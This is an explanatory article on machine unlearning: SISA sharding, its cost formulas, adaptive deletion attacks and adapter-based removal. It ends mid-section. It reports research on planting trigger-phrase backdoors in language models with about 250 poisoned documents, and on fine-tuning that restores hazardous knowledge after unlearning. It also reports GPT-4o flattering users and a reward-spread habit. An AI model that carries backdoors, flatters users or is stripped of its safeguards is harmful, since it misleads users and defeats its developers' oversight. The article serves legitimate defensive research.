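# Training AI models so that data, capabilities or updates can be removed later

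## Why removal has to be prepared before training

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data, or an ability learned from that data, from a trained model. It began as a response to privacy law in the European Union, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers have since applied it to copyrighted text, dangerous knowledge and training mistakes. Most methods try to repair a finished model. In a smaller body of work, developers arrange the training so that they can later remove part of what the model learned. For example, they may train separate models on separate portions of the data, or keep a log that lets them rerun part of the training.

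Developers have to prepare for removal before training, despite the drawbacks, because they can't simply delete a document from a finished model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model is not a database. It has no entry for a document that someone could find and erase.

### How one document reaches every weight

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, which in a large language model are billions of numbers. They start out random. A training program draws a small batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts it (the loss), and computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little (the gradient). Then it shifts the weights:

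new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant. The program repeats this step with batch after batch, often more than a hundred thousand times.

The trouble is that the gradient depends on the values of the weights when the program computes it. Suppose a toy network has a single weight that starts at 0, and each number in the data moves the weight halfway towards that number. The first number is 4, so the weight moves to 2. The second is 10, so it moves to 6. Someone now wants to remove the 4. Subtracting its step of 2 leaves a weight of 4, but training on the 10 alone would have given 5. The results differ because the first step shortened the second from 5 to 4.

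In a model with one weight and two training steps, a line of algebra corrects the error. No equivalent existed for deep networks when Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described the problem in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They attribute the difficulty partly to each update depending on all the earlier ones. Training also involves chance, because the program draws its batches in random order and parallel hardware may finish its calculations in a different order each time. Methods for tracing a prediction back to training data existed, but they required a lot of computation and did not show how to correct the weights.

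Developers can prepare for removal by saving checkpoints during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one point in training, sometimes saved with the internal state of the optimizer (the part of the program that sets the size of each step, usually from running averages of past gradients). If a developer has a checkpoint from before the model trained on an unwanted document, they can resume training from there without the document, rather than having to start again from random weights.

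Language models go through several phases of training. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. All these phases ordinarily change the same weights, so later training builds on the results of earlier training.

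Some designs prevent new data from changing most of the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a base model whose weights stay frozen; LoRA is the most common kind. Removing the adapter also removes whatever it learned. An expert is one of several parallel sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, where a component called the router picks which experts process each token (a word or piece of a word). In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, removing an expert does not remove everything learned from a particular source, because the router may send text from any source to any expert, and all the experts share the layers around them.

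### What developers have wanted to remove

Models learn hazardous knowledge from ordinary pretraining text. The usual measure of this knowledge is WMDP, a multiple-choice test with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly answered 64.0% of a filtered set of the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. A test score is a rough proxy for the ability to do harm. But the model's weights are public, so other people can fine-tune away any refusals its maker trained into it.

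Attackers can deliberately plant poisoned documents in training data, and the developer may learn of them late. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. On this evidence, a model's size gives no protection, although earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer.

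More training on clean text is an unreliable cure. Souly and colleagues tried it with a second backdoor, one that switched the output from English to German, in a 6.9-billion-weight model from the Pythia family. The backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. (They could run this cheaply because Pythia's makers had published intermediate checkpoints with the optimizer states, so that the experiment could start from the halfway point, 71,000 batches in.)

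When a mistaken reward causes an unwanted behaviour, there is at first no bad document to look for. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared without the personality, and staff later found many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to reduce the mentions. This habit was harmless, but if a reward accidentally favoured flattery or concealment, that behaviour could spread in the same way.

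### Four aims that go by one name

These cases call for different things, and "unlearning" has become the word for all of them.

Removing the influence of particular data, called the forget set, means producing a model equivalent to one trained only on the remaining data, called the retained data. A person who invokes the right to erasure wants this. It would also help a company that has found 250 poisoned documents, though the company could accept less. Bourtoule and colleagues remark that their guarantee is far stricter than poisoning requires, since undoing the damage is enough in that case.

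Removing a capability means that the model can no longer do something, wherever it learned to do it, and there may be no list of documents to remove. Neither data removal nor capability removal guarantees the other. Bogen and colleagues observe that an image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because such models generalise beyond their examples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the opposite failure with a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If the developer only blocks the answers to those problems, the model passes the usual tests but keeps the reasoning skill it gained from the solutions. Under data removal, the model may keep that skill only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it. They would reserve "unlearning" for data removal, a good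 rule that most of the literature ignores, and they classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression.

Rollback is a return to an earlier saved version of a model, either to put it back in service or to use it as the starting point for new training. It can be quick. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version in about 24 hours, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But rollback discards every improvement made since the saved version along with the fault, and it does not remove anything that version had already learned, such as hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

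Showing an auditor what happened is a separate problem, because inspecting the new weights cannot confirm that the data have been removed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two datasets with no record in common can lead to the same weights. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient, and a developer can exploit this to present a model as the product of data it was not trained on. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the procedure. Evidence of one kind of removal also cannot replace evidence of another. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish deleting a source record, blocking an output and changing the weights, and ask for separate tests of each.

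### What "exact" means

Bourtoule and colleagues define a precise standard for removing data. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D and one user's data d, then applies an unlearning procedure to d. Because training involves chance, this process could produce many possible models, each with its own probability. Training on D alone also gives a probability distribution over possible models. The procedure achieves exact unlearning when the two distributions are identical.

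The definition compares distributions of models because two training runs on the same data end with different weights. The developer doesn't have to retrain from scratch, as long as the procedure guarantees the same distribution that retraining would give. This is stronger than differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model. That limit has to stay above zero, because at zero the model could learn nothing.

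Whether removal is exact depends on what counts as the same training. If a developer always trains several small models on separate parts of the data, the result of removal must match a freshly trained set of small models. It does not have to match a single large model trained on the same data, so removal can be exact even if the small models perform worse than the large one would have.

Approximate unlearning is a looser version that allows the two distributions to differ by up to a stated tolerance. The standard for comparison is still a model retrained without the forget set. Much of what people publish as unlearning for language models doesn't use this standard.

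### How repairs come undone

Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a finished model without preparation during training. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the training step on the texts to be forgotten (the forget set) so that the network predicts them worse. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, notes that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can wreck the rest of the model. Most variants therefore add a term that preserves performance on retained data. Another popular method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the network's internal activations towards a random direction whenever it processes hazardous text. *SoK* classifies gradient ascent as an attempt at removal and RMU as suppression.

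A relearning test takes a model that has undergone unlearning, fine-tunes it on a little of the removed material, and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The fine-tuning might simply teach the facts again, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all the facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Any recovery on those 157 had to come from information still in the weights. For facts from pretraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, with all three kinds of unlearning method they tried, including RMU.

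In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues ran a test like the October 2024 one on Llama-3.1-8B, using older and newer methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on cybersecurity questions from WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Treatment | Cyber questions after unlearning | After the relearning test | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
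| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| "MLP Breaking", which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their old values | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| The same, filtering the most widely shared directions out of each update | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| The same, also keeping those directions out of the unlearning loss | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU brought the model's accuracy close to the guessing level, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of the knowledge. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score by twelve points, for very little benefit.

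Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation. The activations inside a network vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the network along those directions, and fine-tuning on related text reverses those changes first. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along a given direction is about 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T), where σ² is the variance along that direction, T the number of fine-tuning steps and c a constant. Fine-tuning therefore reverses changes along high-variance directions within a few steps but hardly affects those along low-variance ones. The last row of the table is for a method that targets the low-variance directions.

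Even well-intentioned fine-tuning can bring back what a model has unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions asking for the full names of other authors, and the forgotten names came back. Questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born, had much less effect, so similar wording mattered more than similar subject. A customer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo a removal without knowing that there had been one.

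Any network can learn a subject with enough training, so the speed of relearning means little without a comparison. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using small models trained on Wikipedia. After the unlearning method RMU had suppressed one model's knowledge of biology, the model returned to its old level within 50 fine-tuning steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained on data filtered to exclude biology and related subjects needed 350 steps to reach that level.

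Some recent post-hoc unlearning methods are harder to undo. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports more resistance when a developer follows unlearning with distillation, which trains another network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. This requires a further training run. In *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), the best variant stayed close to a model trained without the forget set throughout a relearning test that used a tenth of the forgotten material. Post-hoc unlearning therefore does not always fail. It may become good enough for suppressing a capability, although Xiao and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) for later work. The objection is stronger when the goal is to remove the influence of data. Resistance to a particular attack does not prove that the distributions are equal, and it gives an auditor no evidence connecting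 the new weights to the document somebody asked to have removed.

### What preparation costs

Retraining without the forget set meets the definition, and the only preparation it needs is a record good enough to find the data. However, it requires another full training run. Developers can handle removal requests in batches, but they would still have to retrain repeatedly as new requests arrive. Any arrangement that reduces the work of removal adds a burden elsewhere.

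Preparing for removal can make a model worse and more expensive to train, store and serve. A network that learns from only part of the data, or with only part of its weights, may be worse at everything, including for users who never ask for a removal. Training can take more compute because the developer runs extra training or because the model learns less from each step. Saved checkpoints can also take up a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the weights take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common optimizer keeps two more numbers per weight, which add 64 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a thousand checkpoints fill 80 terabytes. Each use of the model costs the developer more if several networks must answer every question or if the right adapter has to be loaded first.

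The size of the removable unit also matters. It may be a single document, everything from one contributor, a whole subject, or all training since a certain date. If the smallest removable unit is a module trained on a million documents, a developer asked to remove one of them must either delete the module, losing what it learned from the other 999,999, or retrain it without that document.

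## Splitting the data among separate models (SISA)

Retraining a module without an unwanted document takes less compute if the module is small. Bourtoule and colleagues used this idea in 2019 in a training method they called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data among many models and trains each one separately, so deleting a record means retraining only one of them. Ren and colleagues treat SISA as the representative method of exact unlearning, and researchers still compare new designs with it.

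### From training to deletion

The developer shuffles the training records, divides them into S non-overlapping parts of equal size, called shards, and trains one model on each, usually with the same architecture and settings. In ordinary large-scale training, computers that process different parts of the data exchange gradients to update one shared model. In SISA, the models don't exchange gradients, so a record can affect the weights of only one model.

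The developer also divides each shard into R slices. The model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.

To classify an input such as a photograph, each model picks a label, and the system outputs the label with the most votes. A variant averages the probabilities that the models give to each label, which preserves information about close second choices. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training another model to weight the votes. The gain in accuracy was modest, and the added model might need retraining after a deletion because it would also have learned from the data.

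Suppose a developer splits 600,000 records into 20 shards of 30,000, and each shard into 50 slices of 600. Someone then asks the developer to delete a record in slice 31 of shard 7. The developer deletes the record, that shard's final model, and every checkpoint that reflects slice 31. Training then resumes from the checkpoint saved just before slice 31 and repeats the last 20 stages. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they stay in use unchanged.

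This removal is exact because training 20 such models from scratch without the record would give the same distribution of results. The guarantee comes from the procedure, so it is fairly easy to explain to an auditor. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that an authority could inspect the code, although it would still have to trust the developer to run that code. The developer also needs an index of where every record went, including copies, because if a second copy of the deleted text sits in shard 12, that shard's model still reflects it.

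### What a deletion costs

Training time rises in proportion to the number of records that a model processes, so the cost of a deletion can be counted in records. Take K requests that the developer handles together. Each request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. Otherwise the shard's model needs retraining. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

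1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, a single request affects 5% of them. Twenty requests affect about 64%, since some shards receive several requests and others none, and sixty requests affect about 95%. Sharding therefore saves almost no retraining once requests average three per shard. Adding shards doesn't change this, because the share of shards left unaffected, (1 − 1/S)^(3S) for S shards, stays close to e^(−3), or 5%.

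If a developer handles the requests one at a time, 20 deletions that each retrain one of 20 shards add up to about one full training run, compared with 20 full runs for a single model. Sharding therefore keeps its full advantage when the developer has to act on every request immediately. It helps less when requests can accumulate, because the developer could then retrain a single model once for the whole batch.

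Slicing reduces retraining only modestly, because each stage adds a slice to the data already used, so later stages take longer. With four slices, the stages process 1, 2, 3 and 4 slices' worth of data, 10 in all. If the unwanted record is in slice 1, the developer has to repeat all 10. If it is in slice 2, 3 or 4, the developer has to repeat 9, 7 or 4 respectively. The average is 7.5, or 75% of the shard's training.

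In general, a shard with R slices costs R(R+1)/2 units to train, and a request in slice r spares the stages before r, which cost r(r−1)/2. The average of that saving over all R slices is (R²−1)/6. Dividing it by the total gives a saved share of (R−1)/(3R), so the expected share of the shard's training to repeat is

(2R+1)/(3R)

For 50 slices this is 67%, and it never falls below two thirds, however many slices there are, so slicing alone saves at most a third. The saving shrinks quickly when several requests fall in one shard, because the developer has to retrain from the earliest affected slice. With many slices, k requests in the same shard leave an average saving of about 2/((k+1)(k+2)), which is a third for one request, a sixth for two and a tenth for three.

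Slicing needs no extra computing during the original training if the developer shortens each stage to compensate. When Bourtoule and colleagues kept total training time equal in this way, slicing did not reduce accuracy. It does need extra storage. Twenty shards of 50 slices produce a thousand checkpoints, or 80 terabytes for the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example. At the cheapest cloud price Bourtoule and colleagues quote, 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the checkpoints costs about $1,840 a month, which is small compared with the cost of training 20 such models.

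### Speed and accuracy in the experiments

For a single request, using 20 shards and 50 slices reduces the expected retraining to 3.4% of a full run, a speed-up of about 30 times. Bourtoule and colleagues report much smaller speed-ups with this arrangement because they processed 4 to 39 requests in one batch, removing 0.003% of each dataset. The table gives their results and the average number of training examples per class for each model. Purchase contains shopping records, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories. Mini-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 categories.

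| Dataset | Classes | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost | Examples per class per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 2 | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points | 6,250 |
| SVHN | 10 | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points | 3,024 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | 8.01 times | 16.7 points | 64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) | 64 |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. For these numbers of requests, the formulas for shards and slices predict speed-ups of about 4.2, 2.2, 7.9 and 1.4, which agree well with the measured savings. Both the formulas and the measurements count records to reprocess, not hours, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

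The loss of accuracy tracks the number of examples per class available to each model, shown in the last column. ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet differ tenfold in size, but both leave each model with 64 examples per class, and accuracy falls sharply on both. Voting makes up for only part of the individual models' lower accuracy. Using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 points even on simple tasks. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes reduced the average loss in top-5 accuracy from 16.14 points to 11.77 across the settings tried on ImageNet.

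A cruder alternative to SISA is to train one model on a single shard and ignore the rest of the data. Most deletion requests would then require no retraining, and with 20 shards, the total retraining would be a twentieth of SISA's. A speed-up alone is therefore little evidence that a method is useful. The reason to train SISA's many models is that they were consistently more accurate than the single model.

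Bourtoule and colleagues propose transfer learning to close the accuracy gap on hard tasks. The developer starts every shard's model from the same base model, already trained on public data, and uses the shards only to adapt it. They summarise the remaining loss as about 2 points. They tested this by training the base model on ImageNet and sharding a different dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small pictures in a hundred classes, so the test does not show that transfer learning reduces the loss on ImageNet itself. With 10 shards, the loss was about 4 points when only the model's first guess counted and under 1 point when any of its top five guesses counted. The removal guarantee also does not cover the base model, because retraining a CIFAR-100 shard cannot remove an ImageNet photograph from it.

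Whether SISA's speed-ups matter depends on how many people ask for their data to be removed. Citing Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that requests concern about one record in a million. A dataset of a million records would therefore get one request, which is the best case for SISA. A dataset of a billion records would get a thousand, and if the developer handled them in one batch, all 20 shards would need retraining. Keeping to fewer than three requests per shard would take more than 333 shards. The larger dataset could support more shards without leaving any of them with too little data, but the developer would then have to store, maintain and run hundreds of models. Ren and colleagues see this trade-off as a limit on how far the method can scale.

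### Choosing what goes into a shard

Random placement is wasteful when requests come in groups. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) imagine a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a model. If the guild has 60 books and the developer scattered them randomly across 20 shards, the withdrawal affects 95% of the shards, compared with 5% if all the books were in one shard.

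Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this idea for a company operating in three countries, where people in one country were ten times as likely to request deletion as people in another. They sorted the records by probability of deletion and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a limit, so the records most likely to be deleted ended up in a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

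The SISA paper itself warns that people whom a model serves badly may be more likely to want their data removed, and that grouping them in a small shard could make the model serve them even worse.

Even random sharding can put some groups at a disadvantage. Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, argue that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. Suppose a class has only 10 examples, split at random among 20 shards. Each shard has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%, of containing none of them, so on average about 12 of the 20 models never train on the class and cannot vote for it. The other eight train on only one or two examples each. Even if all eight recognise the class, they can be outvoted if the other 12 agree on a common class. This failure would barely lower overall accuracy, because so few test examples belong to the class.

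Copying rare examples into several shards would help, but deleting one of those examples would then require retraining on every shard that contains it. *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (2023) describes a method that gives up strict isolation and lets models draw on selected other shards, which improves accuracy considerably but modestly increases the expected computation per deletion. Both methods lose some of the savings that justified sharding, but this may be worthwhile for a medical classifier, where the rare class could be the disease that matters most.

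Removing a whole class or subject is even harder, because its examples are normally in every random shard and so every model needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to image classifiers that have to drop an entire class. For hazardous knowledge in a language model, the developer could sort the data by subject, put all the virology into one shard, and delete that shard's model when necessary. This would require some way of sending each question to the right model. With a simple vote, 19 models that know no virology would outvote the one that does, so the system would hardly have the knowledge even before the deletion.

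Poisoned documents raise a similar problem. The attack by Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents. If these were spread at random over 20 shards, they would contaminate nearly all of them, so removing their influence would require a full retraining. But each model would have received only about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor in their experiments. Sharding might therefore be better at preventing this attack than at undoing it, unless the attacker planted 20 times as many documents.

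### Requests that depend on the published model

The guarantee of exact removal holds if people's deletion requests don't depend on how the developer randomly split the data. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that it can fail if people look at the published model before deciding what to delete.

Their example uses a dataset with two copies of every record, split into three shards. Each model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its shard and a blank for all others. The three models vote. If the two copies of a record are in different shards, the correct label wins by two votes to one. If both are in the same shard, the blank wins. The copies land in different shards two thirds of the time, so the system labels about two thirds of the records correctly.

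Now someone queries the system and asks to delete exactly the records it gets right. After SISA deletes them, every remaining record has both copies in one shard, and the system gets all of them wrong. A developer who retrained from scratch would reassign the remaining records to shards, and the new system would again get about two thirds of them right. The two procedures give very different models, so the removal isn't exact.

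The same thing happens with real networks. Gupta and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two and six shards on three standard datasets and published all the models. A neural network tends to be overconfident about pictures it has trained on, so they guessed that each picture belonged to the shard whose model gave the correct label the highest probability. They deleted the pictures they had guessed were in half of the shards, then checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. Under fresh retraining this would happen half the time, because the new shards would all be alike. With SISA the frequency differed from one half on all three datasets.

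People have good reasons to make requests of this kind, since a published model may have revealed something about them. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a woman who tries a new language model and sees nothing to worry about. A few weeks later, after other people's deletions have changed the weights, she finds that it outputs her personal information. If she then asks for her data to be deleted, her request depends on the model she saw. Cianfarani and Cohen also report that definitions ignoring this dependence are still popular among researchers, five years after the problem became known.

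How much this matters depends on what the guarantee is for. Even in the example with lookup tables, no model still in service has trained on a deleted record. But the way the remaining records are distributed among the shards still reflects the deletions. This violates the formal definition, and an observer might learn something from it about whose records were deleted. It's a much smaller exposure than a model that can still recite the deleted text, and it would probably make no difference to a claim about copyright or poisoning.

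Gupta and colleagues propose to fix this by hiding the random choices. The developer draws each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none. The models stay secret, and users see only their combined answers, with enough random noise added that the answers reveal little about which records went into which shards. This applies differential privacy to the random choices of the training procedure rather than, as usual, to the data. Each answer still leaks a little information, so the developer keeps a running total of this leakage and retrains everything with new shards when the total reaches a fixed limit.

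These conditions are hard to live with. If a record enters each of 20 shards with probability 1/20, about 36% of the records end up in none of them and teach the system nothing. The limit on leakage can also run out very fast. The number of answers allowed between full retrainings is

ε² / (8 · ε′² · ln(1/δ))

where ε is the total leakage permitted, ε′ the leakage per answer and δ a small probability of failure. With ε at 0.5, the highest value that the theorem covers, ε′ at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, the developer has to retrain everything after 22 answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. They had more success in practice: modest amounts of noise during training were enough to defeat their own attack, with little loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but it only covers the attack they tried. The remedy with the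 proof also excludes any developer who releases model weights to the public.

### Why language models are a poor fit

SISA's vote works because classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so several can easily give the same answer. Twenty language models asked to summarise a report will write 20 different summaries, so none will have a majority. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote for models that estimate totals or generate artificial data. It added up the estimates and pooled the artificial data, but pooling doesn't help a user who wants one summary.

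A developer could combine language models one token at a time. Each model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the system averages these probabilities, picks a token and repeats. Averaging requires no training, so removal remains exact. Every token needs a pass through all the models, so running 20 full-sized models takes 20 times as much compute as running one. The developer could make each model a twentieth of the size to keep the total compute level, but the answers would probably get worse.

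The other difficulty is that each model sees only part of the data. In a language model, most facts resemble rare classes. If 10 documents mention a fact, only about eight of 20 models will see it, usually just once. Averaging may work better than voting for such facts, since the models that don't know the answer may spread their probability over many wrong ones. But it cannot supply connections that no single model could learn, such as one between a theorem in one shard and its application in another. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes this as the general drawback of isolating sources in separate weights, which makes removal easier but prevents the model from learning jointly from different sources.

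Even the reduced cost of a deletion is high at this scale. If pretraining cost $100 million, removing one document from one of 20 shards would cost $5 million, or about $3.4 million with slices. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. (A language model that reads most of its data only once could also do without slices and resume from an ordinary checkpoint, as replay methods do.)

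Researchers have therefore mostly tried sharding on smaller language tasks or on fine-tuning. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) tested a version of SISA with 5 shards and 16 slices. When training data was scarce, it did much worse than BERT-base, a standard language model of the time. The suggested reason is that the model overfits because it goes over each small slice several times before the next one is added. Slicing did no harm on SVHN and Purchase, which have hundreds of thousands of records, so the claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy seems to hold only when there is plenty of data.

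*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) describes efficient removal of pretraining data as an open problem and proposes avoiding the need for it. The developer would pretrain without any data that might later have to be removed and introduce that data during fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller and SISA is practical. Another option is to put the sensitive examples in the prompt, so that removing one doesn't require changing the weights. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses the fine-tuning approach, with adapters that the developer can switch off.

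*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) addresses the problem of running many models at once. SISA keeps S models of M weights each, and a deletion requires retraining on about 1/S of the remaining tasks. Merging combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models into a single model, for example by averaging them. Users then run one network, and after a deletion the developer merges again without the affected model. It is still unclear how to preserve accuracy when merging many models, as a developer with many contributors would need to do.

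Moving the removable data to fine-tuning works only if the base model was not trained on it. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* assumes that it was not. A hospital's private records may well meet this condition, but a novel or news article that has been on the public web for years may already be in the pretraining data, perhaps in several copies. Deleting it from a fine-tuning shard would not remove those copies' influence on the base model.

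## Adapters that can be switched off (S3T and SAFE)

If the only data a developer may have to remove is fine-tuning data, the shards can share one frozen base model, which supplies the general ability, and the developer can train a small adapter for each shard. Only the adapters learn from the data that may have to be removed, so the developer can remove a shard by switching off its adapter. Each shard also takes little storage because it needs only an adapter instead of a full-sized model.

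### The size of an adapter

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. Many versions also multiply BA by a constant, as *BLADE* (2026) does. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 16,777,216 weights, and B and A together have 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Setting BA to zero restores the original layer exactly.

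At the same ratio, an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model would have about 62 million weights and take 125 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A thousand such adapters would fill 125 gigabytes, compared with 16 terabytes for a thousand copies of the full model.

Adapters reduce computation less than they reduce storage. Training an adapter still requires running every record through the frozen network and sending gradients back through it. Skipping the gradients for W saves roughly a third of the arithmetic per record. Most of the saving comes from processing less data, since a deletion repeats part of the fine-tuning and none of the pretraining.

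Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, tried a simple version on four base models with about 7 billion weights each. They trained one adapter for each of 21 websites, and to delete a page they retrained that site's adapter. They reported that the retrained part was less than 0.1% of the base model's weights. This seems inconsistent with their settings, because rank 64 on every linear layer comes to 2% or 3% by the arithmetic above.

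Their system uses a separate retrieval model to pick the adapter whose data best match the query, whereas SISA combines answers from all its models. The retrieval model picked the right adapter 69% to 81% of the time. With Mistral-7B, imperfect picking raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, where 1 is perfect) from 1.4 to 1.9. Blocking the right adapter raised it to 28.2. Mixing the two best matches gave 34.8, so these adapters did not combine well. Fleshman and colleagues fitted the retrieval model to sample pages from each site, so a deletion may require refitting it too, though this takes little compute.

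### S3T: one block of layers per slice

Retraining an adapter can still interrupt a running service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, describes S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training), which postpones retraining for as long as possible. The developer divides the data into shards and slices, as in SISA, but matches each slice to a block of the network's layers.

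With four slices, the developer first trains the adapters in the top block, nearest the output, on slice 1, with the other adapters switched off. The developer then freezes those adapters and trains the ones in the next block down on slices 1 and 2, the third block on slices 1 to 3, and the bottom block on all four. A record in slice 3 can so have influenced only the bottom two blocks. To delete it, the developer switches off the adapters in those two blocks, and the model keeps running with the rest.

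Chowdhury and colleagues call this exact unlearning, and no remaining weight depends on the deleted record. But the model has also lost the other records in slice 3 and all of slice 4, which retraining from scratch would have kept. The removal is exact only if the forget set includes those records.

The order of the slices determines how many adapters a deletion disables. If four slices are trained in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a request that affects slice 4 disables only the last adapter, while one that affects slice 1 disables every adapter in the shard. So the developer trains several sets of adapters in advance, each on a different ordering, and after a deletion uses the set that has lost the least. For four slices, rotating the sequence gives the orderings (1, 2, 3, 4), (4, 1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4, 1), and each slice comes last in one of them. The table shows which slices the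 best remaining set has learned from.

| Slices hit by requests | One ordering (1, 2, 3, 4) | Four rotations | All 24 orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1 | none | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 and 2 | none | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 1 and 3 | none | 2 or 4 | 2, 4 |

After one random deletion request, a single ordering keeps 1.5 slices on average, while the rotations always keep three. The rotations keep fewer when requests hit both slices 1 and 3, because no rotation has 2 and 4 as its first two slices.

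Slices that are more likely to receive deletion requests should come later in the training order. Suppose the chances are 50%, 40% and 10% for slices 1, 2 and 3. After one request, the ordering (1, 2, 3) keeps 0.6 slices on average, while (3, 2, 1) keeps 1.4. Chowdhury and colleagues give an algorithm that uses these chances to choose a varied set of orderings.

### How many requests S3T can absorb

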